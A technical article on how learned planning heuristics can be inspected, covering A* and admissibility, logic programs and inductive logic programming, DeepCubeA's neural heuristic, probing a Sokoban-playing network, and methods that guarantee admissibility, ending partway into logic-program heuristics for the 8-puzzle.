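# Interpretability of Learned Planning Heuristics: Neural Networks, Rules and Logic Programs

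## Heuristic search, logic programs and what an inspection should answer

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with finding a sequence of actions that leads from a given situation to a desired one. Similar problems arise in puzzles, chemical synthesis, quantum circuit design and robot control. Most planning programs search by working out which situations each action would lead to, then which situations follow from those, until they reach the goal. The number of situations usually grows too quickly for a program to examine them all, so it uses a heuristic, a function that estimates how far a situation is from the goal, to decide which to examine next.

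For decades people wrote heuristics by hand. Deep neural networks can now learn good ones from little more than a description of the problem, but a person can tell almost nothing about a heuristic by reading the network's weights. Some researchers therefore learn heuristics as if-then rules, logic programs, formulas or program code, hoping that a person can check the result. That hope conflates three claims: that the representation is readable, that somebody understands the particular heuristic written in it, and that the heuristic is correct. Readable rules can be wrong, or too numerous for anyone to understand as a whole.

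### States, costs and A*

The 8-puzzle is the usual small example. It has eight numbered tiles and one blank in a 3 × 3 frame, and a move slides an adjacent tile into the blank. A state is one arrangement of the tiles. An action leads from one state to another at some cost, here 1 per move, and the cost of a path is the sum of its action costs. Planners also separate the domain, which fixes the predicates and actions, from the instance, which fixes the objects, start state and goal. The goal layout and cell names below come from *Inductive Logic Programming for Heuristic Search* (Panta, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2025). This goal can be reached from 181,440 states.

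```
blank  1  2        idx1  idx2  idx3
  3    4  5        idx4  idx5  idx6
  6    7  8        idx7  idx8  idx9
```

The true cost-to-go of a state s, written h*(s), is the cost of the cheapest path from s to a goal. A heuristic h(s) estimates h*(s).

The best-known algorithm that uses such an estimate is A*, which Hart, Nilsson and Raphael (1968), in *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths*, introduced. A* keeps a queue of states it has reached but not yet expanded, where expanding a state means generating all its successors. For each state n in the queue it knows g(n), the cost of the cheapest path to n found so far, and it computes

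f(n) = g(n) + h(n),

an estimate of the cost of a whole solution that passes through n. It repeatedly takes the state with the smallest f. If that state is a goal, A* stops and returns the path. Otherwise it expands the state and puts the successors in the queue, skipping any that it has already reached at least as cheaply.

Take the start state blank, 4, 2 / 1, 3, 5 / 6, 7, 8, and let h be the number of tiles out of place, leaving out the blank. Tiles 1, 3 and 4 are out of place, so h = 3. The blank sits in a corner and can go right or down. Either move leaves three tiles out of place, so both successors have f = 1 + 3 = 4 and A* has to break the tie arbitrarily. If it picks the downward move, the search runs like this:

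| State taken from the queue | g | h | f |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| blank, 4, 2 / 1, 3, 5 / 6, 7, 8 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1, 4, 2 / blank, 3, 5 / 6, 7, 8 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 1, 4, 2 / 3, blank, 5 / 6, 7, 8 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 1, blank, 2 / 3, 4, 5 / 6, 7, 8 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| blank, 1, 2 / 3, 4, 5 / 6, 7, 8 (goal) | 4 | 0 | 4 |

If the tie had gone the other way, A* would have expanded one useless state, generated new successors with f-values of 5 and 6, and then returned to the other tied state. The optimal path has a cost of 4, so the count of 3 at the start was one too low.

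### Why a low estimate is a safe one

A heuristic is admissible if h(s) ≤ h*(s) in every state. The misplaced-tile count is admissible because every misplaced tile has to move at least once and each move shifts only one tile. The Manhattan distance is also admissible. It adds up the rows and columns between each tile's position and its goal position, which gives 4 for the start state above. The textbook chapter *Solving Problems by Searching* points out that both are exact shortest path lengths for simplified versions of the puzzle. A tile may jump to any cell in the version for the misplaced-tile count, and may slide onto an occupied neighbour in the version for the Manhattan distance. Neither heuristic overestimates, because loosening the rules cannot make the shortest solution longer.

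An admissible heuristic is not necessarily useful, since h = 0 everywhere is also admissible. In the chapter's tests on random instances with 24-move solutions, A* generated 39,135 nodes on average with the misplaced-tile count and 1,641 with the Manhattan distance.

What admissibility buys is a guarantee about the path. Write C* for the cost of a cheapest path from start to goal, and g*(n) for the cheapest cost from the start to n. Hart and colleagues first show that, until A* stops, the queue always holds some state n on a cheapest path with g(n) = g*(n). The start state is one to begin with, and whenever A* expands such a state, the next one along the path enters the queue at the right cost. For this n,

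f(n) = g*(n) + h(n) ≤ g*(n) + h*(n) = C*.

Suppose A* were about to stop at a goal t along a path that costs more than C*. Since h is 0 at a goal, f(t) = g(t) > C* ≥ f(n). But A* always expands the node with the smallest f, so it would have expanded n instead. A* also cannot run forever if every action costs at least some fixed positive amount and a goal is reachable.

Learned heuristics often break the inequality somewhere. The proof survives in a weaker form if the overestimate has a limit, say h(s) ≤ w·h*(s) for some w of at least 1. The same state n then satisfies

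f(n) = g*(n) + h(n) ≤ g*(n) + w·h*(n) ≤ w·(g*(n) + h*(n)) = w·C*,

and the goal at which A* stops has an f no larger than that, so the path costs at most w times the optimum. Thayer and Ruml (2008), in *Faster Than Weighted A*, give this argument for weighted A*, which multiplies an admissible heuristic by w on purpose in order to find a solution sooner. The factor is a worst case. The last inequality gives away (w − 1)·g*(n), which is nothing at the start state and a good deal further along, and on grid maps Thayer and Ruml found solutions far better than the bound promised.

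For example, suppose a heuristic that counts misplaced tiles mistakenly includes the blank. In the state 1, blank, 2 / 3, 4, 5 / 6, 7, 8, which is one move from the goal, tile 1 and the blank are both out of place. The count is 2 but the true cost-to-go is 1, so the heuristic is no longer admissible. However, it overestimates by at most 1, and h* is at least 1 outside the goal, so h ≤ h* + 1 ≤ 2·h* and the bound holds with w = 2.

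A theorem in *Alternative Forms of Bounded Suboptimal Search* (Valenzano, Jabbari Arfaee and colleagues, 2012), which covers additive errors as well as factors, gives a sharper bound of C* + 1 on the length of the path. In the 8-puzzle, no solution can be exactly one move longer than the shortest. If the cells are coloured like a chessboard, each move puts the blank on the other colour, so the solutions from a given start all have even length or all have odd length. A* with the faulty count therefore still always returns a shortest path. Admissibility is sufficient but not necessary for optimal paths, so finding an overestimate does not by itself show that any path gets worse.

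Consistency, a related property, helps when no w is known. *Bidirectional Bounded-Suboptimal Heuristic Search with Consistent Heuristics* (Shperberg, Morad and colleagues, 2025) defines a heuristic h as consistent if h(s) ≤ c(s, s′) + h(s′), where c(s, s′) is the cost of the cheapest path from s to s′. This means that the estimate never drops by more than the cost of that path. *Learning Admissible Heuristics for A\** (2025) recounts a result for heuristics that may overestimate: under some side conditions, the excess cost of the returned path is at most the total inconsistency along the edges of a cheapest path. A few bad values far from any cheapest path then at most slow the search.

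### Facts, rules and negation

A logic program is a set of if-then rules over predicates. This one describes the start state from above and works out which tiles are misplaced:

```
tile(t1).  goal_at(t1, idx2).  at(t1, idx4).
tile(t2).  goal_at(t2, idx3).  at(t2, idx3).
tile(t3).  goal_at(t3, idx4).  at(t3, idx5).
tile(t4).  goal_at(t4, idx5).  at(t4, idx2).
tile(t5).  goal_at(t5, idx6).  at(t5, idx6).
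tile(t6).  goal_at(t6, idx7).  at(t6, idx7).
tile(t7).  goal_at(t7, idx8).  at(t7, idx8).
tile(t8).  goal_at(t8, idx9).  at(t8, idx9).
```

in_place(T)  :- at(T, I), goal_at(T, I).
misplaced(T) :- tile(T), not in_place(T).
```

The last two lines are rules, and everything above them is a fact. In a rule, ":-" means "if" and the comma means "and". Words with a capital letter are variables, and a rule holds for every way of filling them in. So a tile T is in place if it is at some cell I and I is its goal cell. A program entails a fact if the fact follows from its rules and the background knowledge. The only "misplaced" facts this program entails are misplaced(t1), misplaced(t3) and misplaced(t4), and counting them gives h = 3.

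The word "not" stands for negation as failure (written `\+` in Prolog). An atom such as in_place(t4) counts as false when nothing in the program proves it, which is not the case in ordinary logic. If the fact at(t8, idx9) is deleted, the program entails misplaced(t8), although no tile has moved. Restoring the fact removes the conclusion. Cropper and Dumančić (2020), in *Inductive Logic Programming At 30*, call such a logic non-monotonic because adding knowledge can remove conclusions. A reader cannot judge a rule containing "not" on its own, because its effect depends on everything elsewhere that might prove the negated atom.

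Panta and colleagues define "misplaced" without negation. Their rule requires a tile's current cell and goal cell to differ, so a tile with no recorded cell counts as neither in place nor misplaced. Their background file also declares the blank as a tile. Counting misplaced tiles using that tile predicate would include the blank and give the overestimating heuristic described in the previous section, even though the rules look sensible.

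### Programs with more than one answer

Rules can also depend on each other through negation. In the start state the blank can go right or down, and two rules express the choice:

```
move(right) :- not move(down).
move(down)  :- not move(right).
```

Answer-set programming (ASP) defines the meaning of such programs by their stable models, or answer sets, which a solver computes. To test whether a candidate set of atoms is an answer set, we delete every rule whose body negates an atom in the set, then remove the remaining negated atoms from the other rules. The candidate is an answer set if it satisfies the resulting rules and no proper subset of it does. *Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning* (Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues, 2020) gives the full definition, which also handles constraints and choices.

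Guessing {move(right)} removes the second rule, because it negates move(right). The first rule loses its negation and becomes the fact move(right). This matches the guess, so {move(right)} is an answer set. {move(down)} is also an answer set, by the same steps. Guessing both atoms removes both rules, so nothing supports either atom. Guessing neither turns both rules into facts, which the empty set does not satisfy. The program therefore has exactly two answer sets.

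A rule without a head is a constraint, which eliminates answer sets. For example, adding `:- move(right).` leaves only {move(down)}. In a planning program, each answer set can represent one plan, and constraints remove the plans that fail.

### Learning rules from examples

Inductive logic programming (ILP) infers rules from examples of their conclusions. A person supplies background knowledge B, a set of allowed rules, positive examples E⁺ and negative examples E⁻. The learner looks for a hypothesis H, made up of allowed rules, that together with B entails every positive example and no negative one. Cropper and Dumančić call a hypothesis complete if it meets the first condition and consistent if it meets the second. Many systems relax both conditions because real data contain errors, but Popper, the learner that Panta and colleagues use, requires them.

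Suppose the aim is a rule for far(S), meaning that state S is at least two moves from the goal. Let misplaced(S, T) say that the numbered tile T is out of place in S. The positive examples are the four-move start state from above and the two-move state 1, 2, blank / 3, 4, 5 / 6, 7, 8. The negative examples are the goal and the one-move state 1, blank, 2 / 3, 4, 5 / 6, 7, 8. Let each candidate hypothesis consist of one of these rules:

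```
far(S) :- misplaced(S, T).
far(S) :- misplaced(S, t4).
far(S) :- misplaced(S, T), misplaced(S, U), different(T, U).
```

The top rule is inconsistent because the one-move state also has a single misplaced tile. The rule about tile 4 is incomplete because it does not cover the two-move example, where tile 4 is in its goal position. The rule that requires two different misplaced tiles fits all four examples, so a learner would return it.

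The rule is still not a correct definition of far. In the state 5, 1, 2 / 3, 4, blank / 6, 7, 8, tile 5 and the blank have traded places. Only one tile is out of place, so the rule does not fire, yet the blank needs at least three moves to reach its goal position. An ILP result is guaranteed only on its examples. The direction of an error also matters, because only overestimates break admissibility. Suppose a heuristic returns 2 when the learned rule fires and a smaller admissible value otherwise. It underestimates in the state above but stays admissible, because any state with two misplaced tiles needs at least two moves. With the rule that fires on a single misplaced tile, the heuristic would return 2 for the one-move state, which is an overestimate.

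An answer-set program may have several answer sets, so learning one requires a different definition of "covering" an example. ILASP, the learner used by Furelos-Blanco and colleagues, takes examples that list atoms to include and atoms to exclude. A program accepts an example if at least one of its answer sets contains all the included atoms and none of the excluded ones. ILASP searches for a hypothesis with which the program accepts every positive example and no negative one.

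### Four questions for an inspection

Someone who inspects a learned heuristic may want to know quite different things:

- Local: why did this state get this value?
- Global: what does the heuristic do over all states?
- Overestimation: is there a state where h(s) exceeds h*(s), and by what factor?
- Prediction: can a reader who has the heuristic in front of them tell what value a new state will get?

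The misplaced-tile count is easy to explain locally. The start state's count is at least 3 because tiles 1, 3 and 4 are out of place, wherever the other tiles are. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, call such a set of inputs a local sufficient reason, because fixing their values fixes the output. A global sufficient reason is a set of inputs whose values determine the output in every possible state. No set of five tile positions is a global sufficient reason for whether the count is at least 3. When those five tiles are in their goal positions, the other three may be too, giving a count of 0, or they may have rotated among their own goal positions, giving a count of 3.

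Bassan and colleagues prove that whether the global or the local answer is harder to compute depends on the type of model. For linear models, finding a smallest local sufficient reason takes polynomial time, while the global version is coNP-complete, so no efficient general method exists for it under standard assumptions. For decision trees, the global version takes polynomial time and the local one is NP-complete. The global version is also easier for neural networks. These results apply to yes/no classifiers, not to functions that return a cost, but they make it hard to treat one kind of explanation as a by-product of the other.

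Some questions about a readable model are still hard to answer. *On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers* (Audemard, Bellart and colleagues, 2021) considers nine queries, three that ask for explanations and six that verify behaviour, such as whether raising a given input can ever lower the output. Decision trees allow an efficient answer to all nine. Neural networks allow an efficient answer to none, and the same is true of decision lists and of formulas made of alternative conjunctions, which are roughly equivalent to a set of rules for one conclusion. These are worst-case results, so a program of twenty rules may still be easy to check, but writing a model as rules does not guarantee that it will be.

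Whether a heuristic overestimates is a separate question, because the true cost h* is not part of its definition. The definition of the count that includes the blank gives its value in every state, and a child could apply it. To find out that it overestimates, one still has to compare it with the puzzle, either by an argument about moves or by computing true costs. This comparison doesn't require understanding the heuristic. Panta and colleagues computed the true cost-to-go of all 181,440 states, and with such a table a program could certify an opaque network as admissible on the 8-puzzle without anyone learning why it gives the values it does. Most domains are far too large for such a table.

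Whether someone can predict a program's output depends on the reader as well as the program. Panta and colleagues print one learned program in full and describe it as comprehensible. They leave out the programs learned from 500 or more sampled states, which have roughly 1,100 new rules each. Those rules use the same notation as the printed ones, and a patient reader could trace the rules that fired for a single state. Probably no one could remember all the rules and predict the next value, but only an experiment with human readers can settle that.

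### Heuristics and policies

A policy maps states to actions. It picks the next move directly, whereas a heuristic gives each state a number and leaves the choice to a search. In the start state above, a good policy returns "down", but the misplaced-tile count is 3 for both successors and so cannot distinguish them. The tie does no harm under A*, which keeps the other successor in its queue and can return to it, but an agent that only follows a policy has no such queue.

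Heuristics and policies need different checks. A policy gives no estimate to compare with h*, so admissibility does not apply to it. The inspector instead checks whether following the policy reaches the goal and at what cost.

Any heuristic yields a policy if one always moves to the successor with the smallest value, but the policy loses much of the information in the heuristic's values. On the 8-puzzle, h*/3 and 3·h* recommend the same moves, though h*/3 is admissible and 3·h* is three times too high in every state but the goal. Explaining every recommended move would therefore not reveal which of the two heuristics was used.

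## Inspecting a neural heuristic

Many neural heuristics build on DeepCubeA. *Solving the Rubik's Cube with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search* (Agostinelli, McAleer and colleagues, 2019) introduced it to solve the Rubik's Cube and six other puzzles, given little more than the moves and the goal.

### How DeepCubeA learns its estimates

The Rubik's Cube has 4.3 × 10¹⁹ states and only one goal, so random moves from a scrambled cube almost never solve it. DeepCubeA therefore starts from the goal. It makes each training state s by scrambling a solved cube with k random moves, where k is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 30. Then it computes a target,

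h′(s) = min over actions a of [c(s, a) + h(s′)],

where s′ is the state that action a leads to, and h counts as 0 at the goal. The target is the cost of one move plus the network's estimate of the rest, for whichever move makes that sum smallest. Finally, the program adjusts the weights to shrink the squared difference between h(s) and h′(s). This method is approximate value iteration. A frozen copy of the network supplies the values h(s′), and the program updates the copy only when the average error has fallen below 0.05. Updating it at every step sometimes made training unstable.

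The targets can approach the true costs even though they contain estimates. Suppose a table stores h for every state, every entry starts at 0 and every move costs 1. After one round of updates, every state except the goal has the value 1, which is correct for the goal's neighbours. After two rounds, the neighbours still have 1 and all other non-goal states have 2, which is correct for states two moves away. After k rounds, the entry for each state s is the smaller of k and the true cost-to-go h*(s), so correct values spread outwards from the goal and no entry exceeds the true cost.

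In general, the update never creates an overestimate by itself. If h ≤ h* everywhere, then

h′(s) ≤ min over a of [c(s, a) + h*(s′)] = h*(s).

But a network uses the same weights to estimate the value of every state, so changing a weight to improve one estimate changes others too. These side effects and the random initial weights introduce overestimates, which can carry over into later targets.

After training, the network guides a variant of A* that ranks states by λ·g(n) + h(n), with λ = 0.6 for the cube. The search expands the 10,000 best states at a time, so graphics processors can evaluate many successors in parallel. DeepCubeA solved all 1,000 thoroughly scrambled cubes and found a shortest solution for 60.3% of them. Another 36.4% of the solutions were two moves longer than necessary, and 3.3% were four moves longer.

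*Beyond Single-Step Updates* (Hadar, Agostinelli and Shperberg, 2026) changes both the training states and the targets. A DeepCubeA target is the exact cost of one move plus an estimate of the remaining cost. Random scrambles are also a poor sample of the states a search reaches, because a search favours states with low estimates and so often reaches states whose cost the network underestimates. The paper's method runs a short search from each sampled state and trains on the states it expands. The target for each is the cost of the lowest-cost path to the edge of the searched area, plus the estimate at the end of that path. In one illustration, the goal is three moves away, but every immediate successor has an estimate of at least 5. The one-step target is 6, while the longer lookahead reaches the goal and gives the correct value of 3.

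*The DeepXube Software Package for Solving Pathfinding Problems with Learned Heuristic Functions* (Agostinelli, 2026) combines this method with several others. DeepXube can begin training with one-move scrambles and double the maximum scramble length whenever its searches solve half of the training problems. When a search fails, the program can treat a state the search reached as if it were the goal, so that the failure still yields training data. It can also train a network that scores all actions in one pass, and it accepts goals written as answer-set programs. These changes improve the guidance a search gets but don't make the network easier to interpret.

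### Why the weights and the search reveal so little

The cube network's 324 inputs are easy to interpret because each stands for one of six colours at one of 54 sticker positions. They feed into layers of 5,000 and 1,000 units, followed by eight more layers of 1,000 and a single output. These layer sizes give about 14.6 million weights, and nobody assigned any of them to a corner, a face or a subgoal. A misplaced-tile count of 3 can be explained by listing the three tiles, but the network's output comes with no such list.

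Inspecting the weights does not reveal overestimates either. The flawed count that included the blank could also overestimate, but a short argument about moves exposed the error. The network's 14.6 million weights provide no rule from which to start such an argument.

Watching the search does not reliably reveal bad estimates, because A* can recover from them. A theorem in *Learning Admissible Heuristics for A\** states that if A* may reopen states when it finds lower-cost paths to them, the cost of the returned path exceeds the optimal cost C* by at most the largest overestimate on an optimal path. The earlier proof still works because the state n it relies on now has f(n) = C* + (h(n) − h*(n)). If each move on the cube is a quarter turn, the even-or-odd argument from the 8-puzzle also applies, so plain A* would still return a shortest solution with overestimates below 2.

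DeepCubeA, however, uses a weighted form of A*. It ranks states by 0.6·g + h, which gives the same order as g + h/0.6, so the search uses values two-thirds higher than the network's output. This would turn even perfect estimates into overestimates. Some of the overlong solutions may therefore be due to the weighting rather than the network, and the 60.3% reflects both.

Large batches also make it harder to judge a heuristic by its search results. When Hadar and colleagues expanded one state at a time, the cube heuristic trained on one-step targets solved only 68.8% of the test cubes within ten minutes, but it solved them all with batches of 100 or more. They explain that large batches make the search more like breadth-first search, in which the quality of the heuristic matters less. It therefore helps to also test a heuristic with a batch size of 1.

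More accurate estimates also don't always guide search better. Hadar and colleagues tested a variant of their method that took its training states from searches but kept the one-step targets. On the cube, it generated fewer nodes than their full method, although its estimates were less accurate and tended to be too high.

### Comparing estimates with exact costs

Agostinelli and colleagues compared the network's output with the true cost-to-go for 100,000 cubes, each scrambled with 1 to 30 moves. The network overestimated the cost for 33.2% of these cubes, so the heuristic is inadmissible, but it overestimated by more than 1 move for only 2.6%. The average overestimate was 0.24 moves.

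A sample like this estimates the rate of overestimates but not the worst case. Even if 100,000 uniformly random cubes had shown no overestimates, the usual 95% confidence limit would still allow a rate of 3 in 100,000, which is more than 10¹⁵ states on the full cube. The comparison also relied on an optimal solver that uses 182 GB of lookup tables and a good deal of group theory. No practical optimal solver exists for the 35-puzzle, a 6 × 6 version of the sliding-tile puzzle.

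A symmetry test can reveal errors without an optimal solver, because a cube and its mirror image have the same true cost-to-go. When Agostinelli and colleagues ran DeepCubeA on mirror images of the test cubes, 58.3% of the solutions were mirror images of the original ones, and 69.5% of the rest had the same length as the originals. In the remaining pairs, about 13% of the total, the two solutions differ in length, so at least one of them is not a shortest solution. The test misses any error that affects both cubes equally.

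Hadar and colleagues located errors by plotting the heuristic value of each state in the order the search expanded them. A long stretch of low values marks what they call a depression region, where the network underestimates so badly that the search keeps expanding states without getting closer to the goal. They then examined some of the states in these regions. In one from the 35-puzzle, most tiles are in place and the others are close to their positions, but the solution still takes many moves because tiles can only slide into the blank. The network trained on one-step targets gave this state a value of 3.1, while those trained with searches gave it between 14.6 and 16.3. Apparently the one-step network had learned something like a rule that few misplaced tiles mean a short solution. Underestimates like this do not threaten admissibility, but they can fill the memory with useless states.

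### Plotting a network on simple corridors

If exact costs are hard to get, one can invent problems in which they are obvious. In *Explainability Insights to Cellular Simultaneous Recurrent Neural Networks for Classical Planning*, Urbanovská and Komenda (2024) did this for networks that pass messages between the cells of a grid for 10 to 30 rounds before returning h. They trained the networks on small boards from Tetris, where blocks have to move into the lower half of the grid, and Rush Hour, where cars have to make way for a red car. The training emphasized ranking states in the right order more than predicting exact values.

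*Interpretability of Learned Planning Heuristics* placed a single block or car in a corridor, between 1 and 30 steps from the goal, and plotted each network's value for every position. A good heuristic's value should rise with distance. In Tetris, the values were mostly in the right order only very close to the goal. Among the Rush Hour networks, one ordered the positions fairly well up to 11 steps from the goal, and another did so mainly at 6 or 7 steps.

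The plots loosely match the search results. On 50 larger Tetris problems, search with the networks solved 46% to 62%, while blind search, which uses no heuristic, solved 84%. The Rush Hour network that did well up to 11 steps from the goal had the best coverage of the four, at 94%, but blind search reached 96%. Solutions in that test set averaged more than 70 moves, so most of a typical solution lay outside the range in which the network had ordered positions well.

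Urbanovská and Komenda acknowledge that their analysis does not fully explain the networks' performance. The Tetris training boards were at most four cells long, so a strange value 25 steps from the goal in a corridor may only mean that the training included nothing similar. A plot of outputs also doesn't show how the network computes them.

### Reading plans inside a Sokoban network

Studies of a network that plays Sokoban examine the computation much more directly. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small warehouse but cannot pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The network is a policy that takes a picture of the board and outputs the next move, with no separate search program or model of the game. It has 1.29 million parameters, and its three recurrent layers run three times before each move. Each layer has 32 channels, which are grids of numbers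 laid out like the board.

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) examines the network with probes, simple models that predict some fact from a network's internal activations. One probe predicts the direction in which a box will next leave a given square. Because a probe can succeed even if the network does not use the information, the researchers also changed the activations just enough to alter the probe's output and checked whether the network's move changed to match.

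| What the probe predicts | Prediction (F1 score, 100 is perfect) | Edits that changed the move as intended |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direction of a box | 86.4 | 49.3% |
| Direction of the player | 72.3 | 7.1% |
| Next box to move | 74.2 | 5.5% |
| Next target to fill | 54.3 | 4.6% |

The probe for the next box predicts fairly well, but editing the activations to suit it rarely had any effect, so a probe's accuracy alone doesn't show that the network uses what the probe detects. Only edits based on the box-direction probe had a strong effect. Their success rate rises to 82.5% if redirecting the box in at least one of the three other directions counts as success. The edits that failed seemed to be mainly those that would have got a box stuck. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) independently found internal plans in a network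 of this type and steered the network by altering them.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, managed without probes. They inspected all 96 channels by hand and found that many are directly readable. For example, a high value at some square of a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. They then read the weights that connect the channels and worked out how a plan forms:

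1. Weights that respond to boxes, the player and targets start short path segments next to them.
2. Other weights extend the segments square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The weights for going straight are larger than those for turning.
3. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a segment and erase it, so that another route can emerge.
4. Where two directions compete on one square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

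The researchers tested this account by changing the network. When they deleted the weights between the "down" and "right" channels on a level with two equally good routes, both plans stayed active. After they multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4, a network trained only on 10 × 10 boards solved a 40 × 40 level. Erasing the stored values of the 59 channels that hold plans reduced the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing a random 37 of the plan channels still reduced it by 41.3%, so the larger number of plan channels does not fully explain the difference.

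This is the strongest evidence against the claim that such networks are opaque, because the researchers changed specific weights and got the behaviour they expected. They also found that the network takes whichever path connects to the target first, which a score on test levels would not reveal. That path is usually the shorter one, but they got the network to take the longer of two.

The later analysis also overturned a negative result. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found no evidence that the network holds several plans at once or has a way to choose between them, and their probe for the value of a plan failed. A year later, analysis of the weights revealed both the competing plans and the mechanism that chooses between them, so a failed probe is weak evidence that something is absent.

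This analysis took two papers and a manual inspection of every channel, though the network has less than a tenth as many weights as DeepCubeA's cube network. Even so, 21 channels have no label, and Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) describe the reverse-engineering as partial. The main mechanisms also appeared in four more networks with the same architecture but different random starting weights, and a simple automatic method could label their channels. Transfer to other architectures looks less certain, because only some of the 2024 study's findings held for a ResNet, which lacks the recurrent layers.

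It is an open question whether the approach would work on a network that outputs h. The Sokoban channels share the board's layout, and a policy has to represent moves somewhere, whereas DeepCubeA's layers have no such layout and only need to produce a cost. The Sokoban network's closest equivalent to a heuristic is a second output that predicts future reward, including a small penalty for every step. Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) suspect that the network computes it by counting active squares in the plan channels. If they are right, this output measures the length of the plan the network has found, and would tend to overestimate the remaining cost whenever a shorter plan exists. DeepCubeA also learned a heuristic for Sokoban, so probing that network for paths would be a natural next step.

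### Guarantees without reading the weights

A user who only wants shortest paths may not need to understand the network if something else prevents it from overestimating. One option is to penalise overestimates during training. *Learning Empirically Admissible Neural Heuristics for Combinatorial Search* (2026) recounts that Ernandes and Gori long ago proposed an asymmetric loss that does this for the 15-puzzle, using optimal path lengths as training data.

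In *Learning Admissible Heuristics for A\**, Futuhi and Sturtevant introduce a newer version, Cross-Entropy Admissibility, for puzzles in which all moves cost the same. The network outputs a probability p(k) for each possible value k. For a state whose correct value is h*, the loss is

−log( Σ (k/h*)^β · p(k) ) − η · log p(h*),

where the sum runs over the values k from 1 to h*. It collects the probability of all values that do not overestimate, with less credit for those that fall further short. The constant β sets how fast the credit shrinks, and the small constant η adds a pull towards the exact value.

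Suppose h* is 4 and the network gives that value a probability of 0.6. Ordinary cross-entropy is then −log 0.6 = 0.51, however the network distributes the remaining 0.4. With β = 1, the main term of the new loss is −log(0.6 + 0.75 · 0.4) = 0.11 if the remaining 0.4 is all on the value 3, but 0.51 if it is all on 5.

Futuhi and Sturtevant tested the loss on pattern databases, which are lookup tables of exact costs for a simplified puzzle, such as the cube with only its eight corner pieces. These costs never exceed those of the full puzzle. The networks were trained to reproduce four such tables in much less memory. With ordinary cross-entropy, they overestimated 0.2% to 15% of the entries. With the new loss, the rate was between 3 × 10⁻⁷ and 9 × 10⁻⁵, so the paper's headline figure of around 10⁻⁶ is too low for some of the tables.

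This makes the heuristics nearly admissible. Multiplying rates by table sizes gives about 26 overestimates among the 88 million corner entries and about 10,000 among the 511 million entries for seven edge pieces. In return, the estimates are stronger. The corner network averages 8.76, while a conventionally compressed table of the same size, which never overestimates, averages 6.84. Because a program can check every entry in these tables, it could also store corrections for the overestimates, which would make the heuristic admissible. This is not possible when there are too many states to list.

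Barral, Cappart and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Admissible Heuristics via Cost Partitioning*, rule out overestimates by design. They start with simplified problems, each of which keeps only one or two variables of the original. The exact cost of solving any one of these is an admissible heuristic, but the sum of several may not be. Suppose a single drive, at a cost of 1, delivers two parcels. A heuristic that follows only parcel A returns 1, and so does one that follows only parcel B. Their sum is 2, which is too high because it counts the drive twice.

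Cost partitioning avoids this by dividing the cost of each action among the simplified problems. In Barral and colleagues' system, a network chooses the shares. Its input consists of Weisfeiler-Leman features, which are counts of node colours obtained by repeatedly combining each graph node's colour with those of its neighbours. For each simplified problem i and action o, it computes a score S(i, o) and converts the scores into weights with the softmax function:

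α(i, o) = exp S(i, o) / Σⱼ exp S(j, o).

For every action o, the weights α(i, o) are positive and sum to 1 over the simplified problems. In simplified problem i, action o has cost α(i, o) · c(o), and hᵢ(s) is the cost of the cheapest solution from s. The heuristic h(s) is the sum of the hᵢ(s).

To see why h is admissible, take a cheapest plan π from s in the original problem. Its cost is h*(s). The same actions also solve every simplified problem, because ignoring variables only removes conditions. The cheapest solution of problem i therefore costs no more than π does there:

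hᵢ(s) ≤ Σ over o in π of α(i, o) · c(o).

Adding this up over all i gives

h(s) ≤ Σ over o in π of c(o) · [Σᵢ α(i, o)] = Σ over o in π of c(o) = h*(s).

The argument relies only on the network's weights being non-negative and summing to 1 for each action. An untrained network would therefore also produce an admissible heuristic, though a weaker one. For example, if two parcels need separate deliveries at a cost of 1 each, the best partition assigns each delivery's full cost to the heuristic that follows that parcel, giving the correct total of 2. An even split gives ½ + ½ = 1.

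The design also makes single values a little easier to explain, since h(s) is a sum with one part for each simplified problem. It is still unclear why the network outputs particular weights, but a mistake in the weights cannot cause an overestimate.

So far, the guarantee has made the learned heuristic considerably slower. On 348 problems from six domains, the learned versions solved between 133 and 137 within 30 minutes per problem. The best conventional partitioning method solved 285, and a method that recomputes the optimal partition in every state solved 157. The learned heuristic needed fewer expansions than a simple greedy partition on most of the problems that both solved, but each evaluation took too long. The network accounted for only 3.42% of the evaluation time, and the rest went into extracting its input features and solving the simplified problems.

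## Learning a heuristic as a logic program

DeepCubeA samples states, computes a new heuristic estimate for each one and trains a neural network to fit those estimates. Any learner that can work from examples could replace the network. Panta and colleagues, including DeepCubeA's first author, Forest Agostinelli, used the same training loop to learn logic programs.

Learning rules for search is an older idea. In 1998, Nakano and colleagues used ILP to learn heuristics for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Their system first learned to compare moves locally, then turned the comparisons into a global heuristic. It relied on a restricted game in which one player must keep giving check, so Panta and colleagues consider it hard to transfer to other search problems. In 2015, Cropper and Muggleton learned robot strategies as recursive logic programs, but these programs did not guide a search.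 The newer method ties its rules to the cost-to-go, which exists in every pathfinding problem.

### One program for each cost

A logic program gives a yes-or-no answer about a state, but a heuristic has to return a number. Panta and colleagues therefore use a table with one program, h[c], for each number of moves c. The program h[c] should entail a state if at least c moves remain. The value h(s) is the largest c whose program entails s, or 0 if no program does.

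These are the first three programs in the one table they print in full, with shorter names:

```
at_least_1(S) :- tile(T), not_in_place(S, T).

at_least_2(S) :- tile4(T), not_in_place(S, T).
at_least_2(S) :- tile1(T), not_in_place(S, T).

at_least_3(S) :- tile(T), not_in_place(S, T),
                 after_tile(T, U), not_in_place(S, U).
```

A state gets a cost of at least 1 if any tile is out of place, at least 2 if tile 1 or tile 4 is out of place, and at least 3 if two consecutively numbered tiles are out of place. The full table has 74 rules and goes up to a cost of 22.

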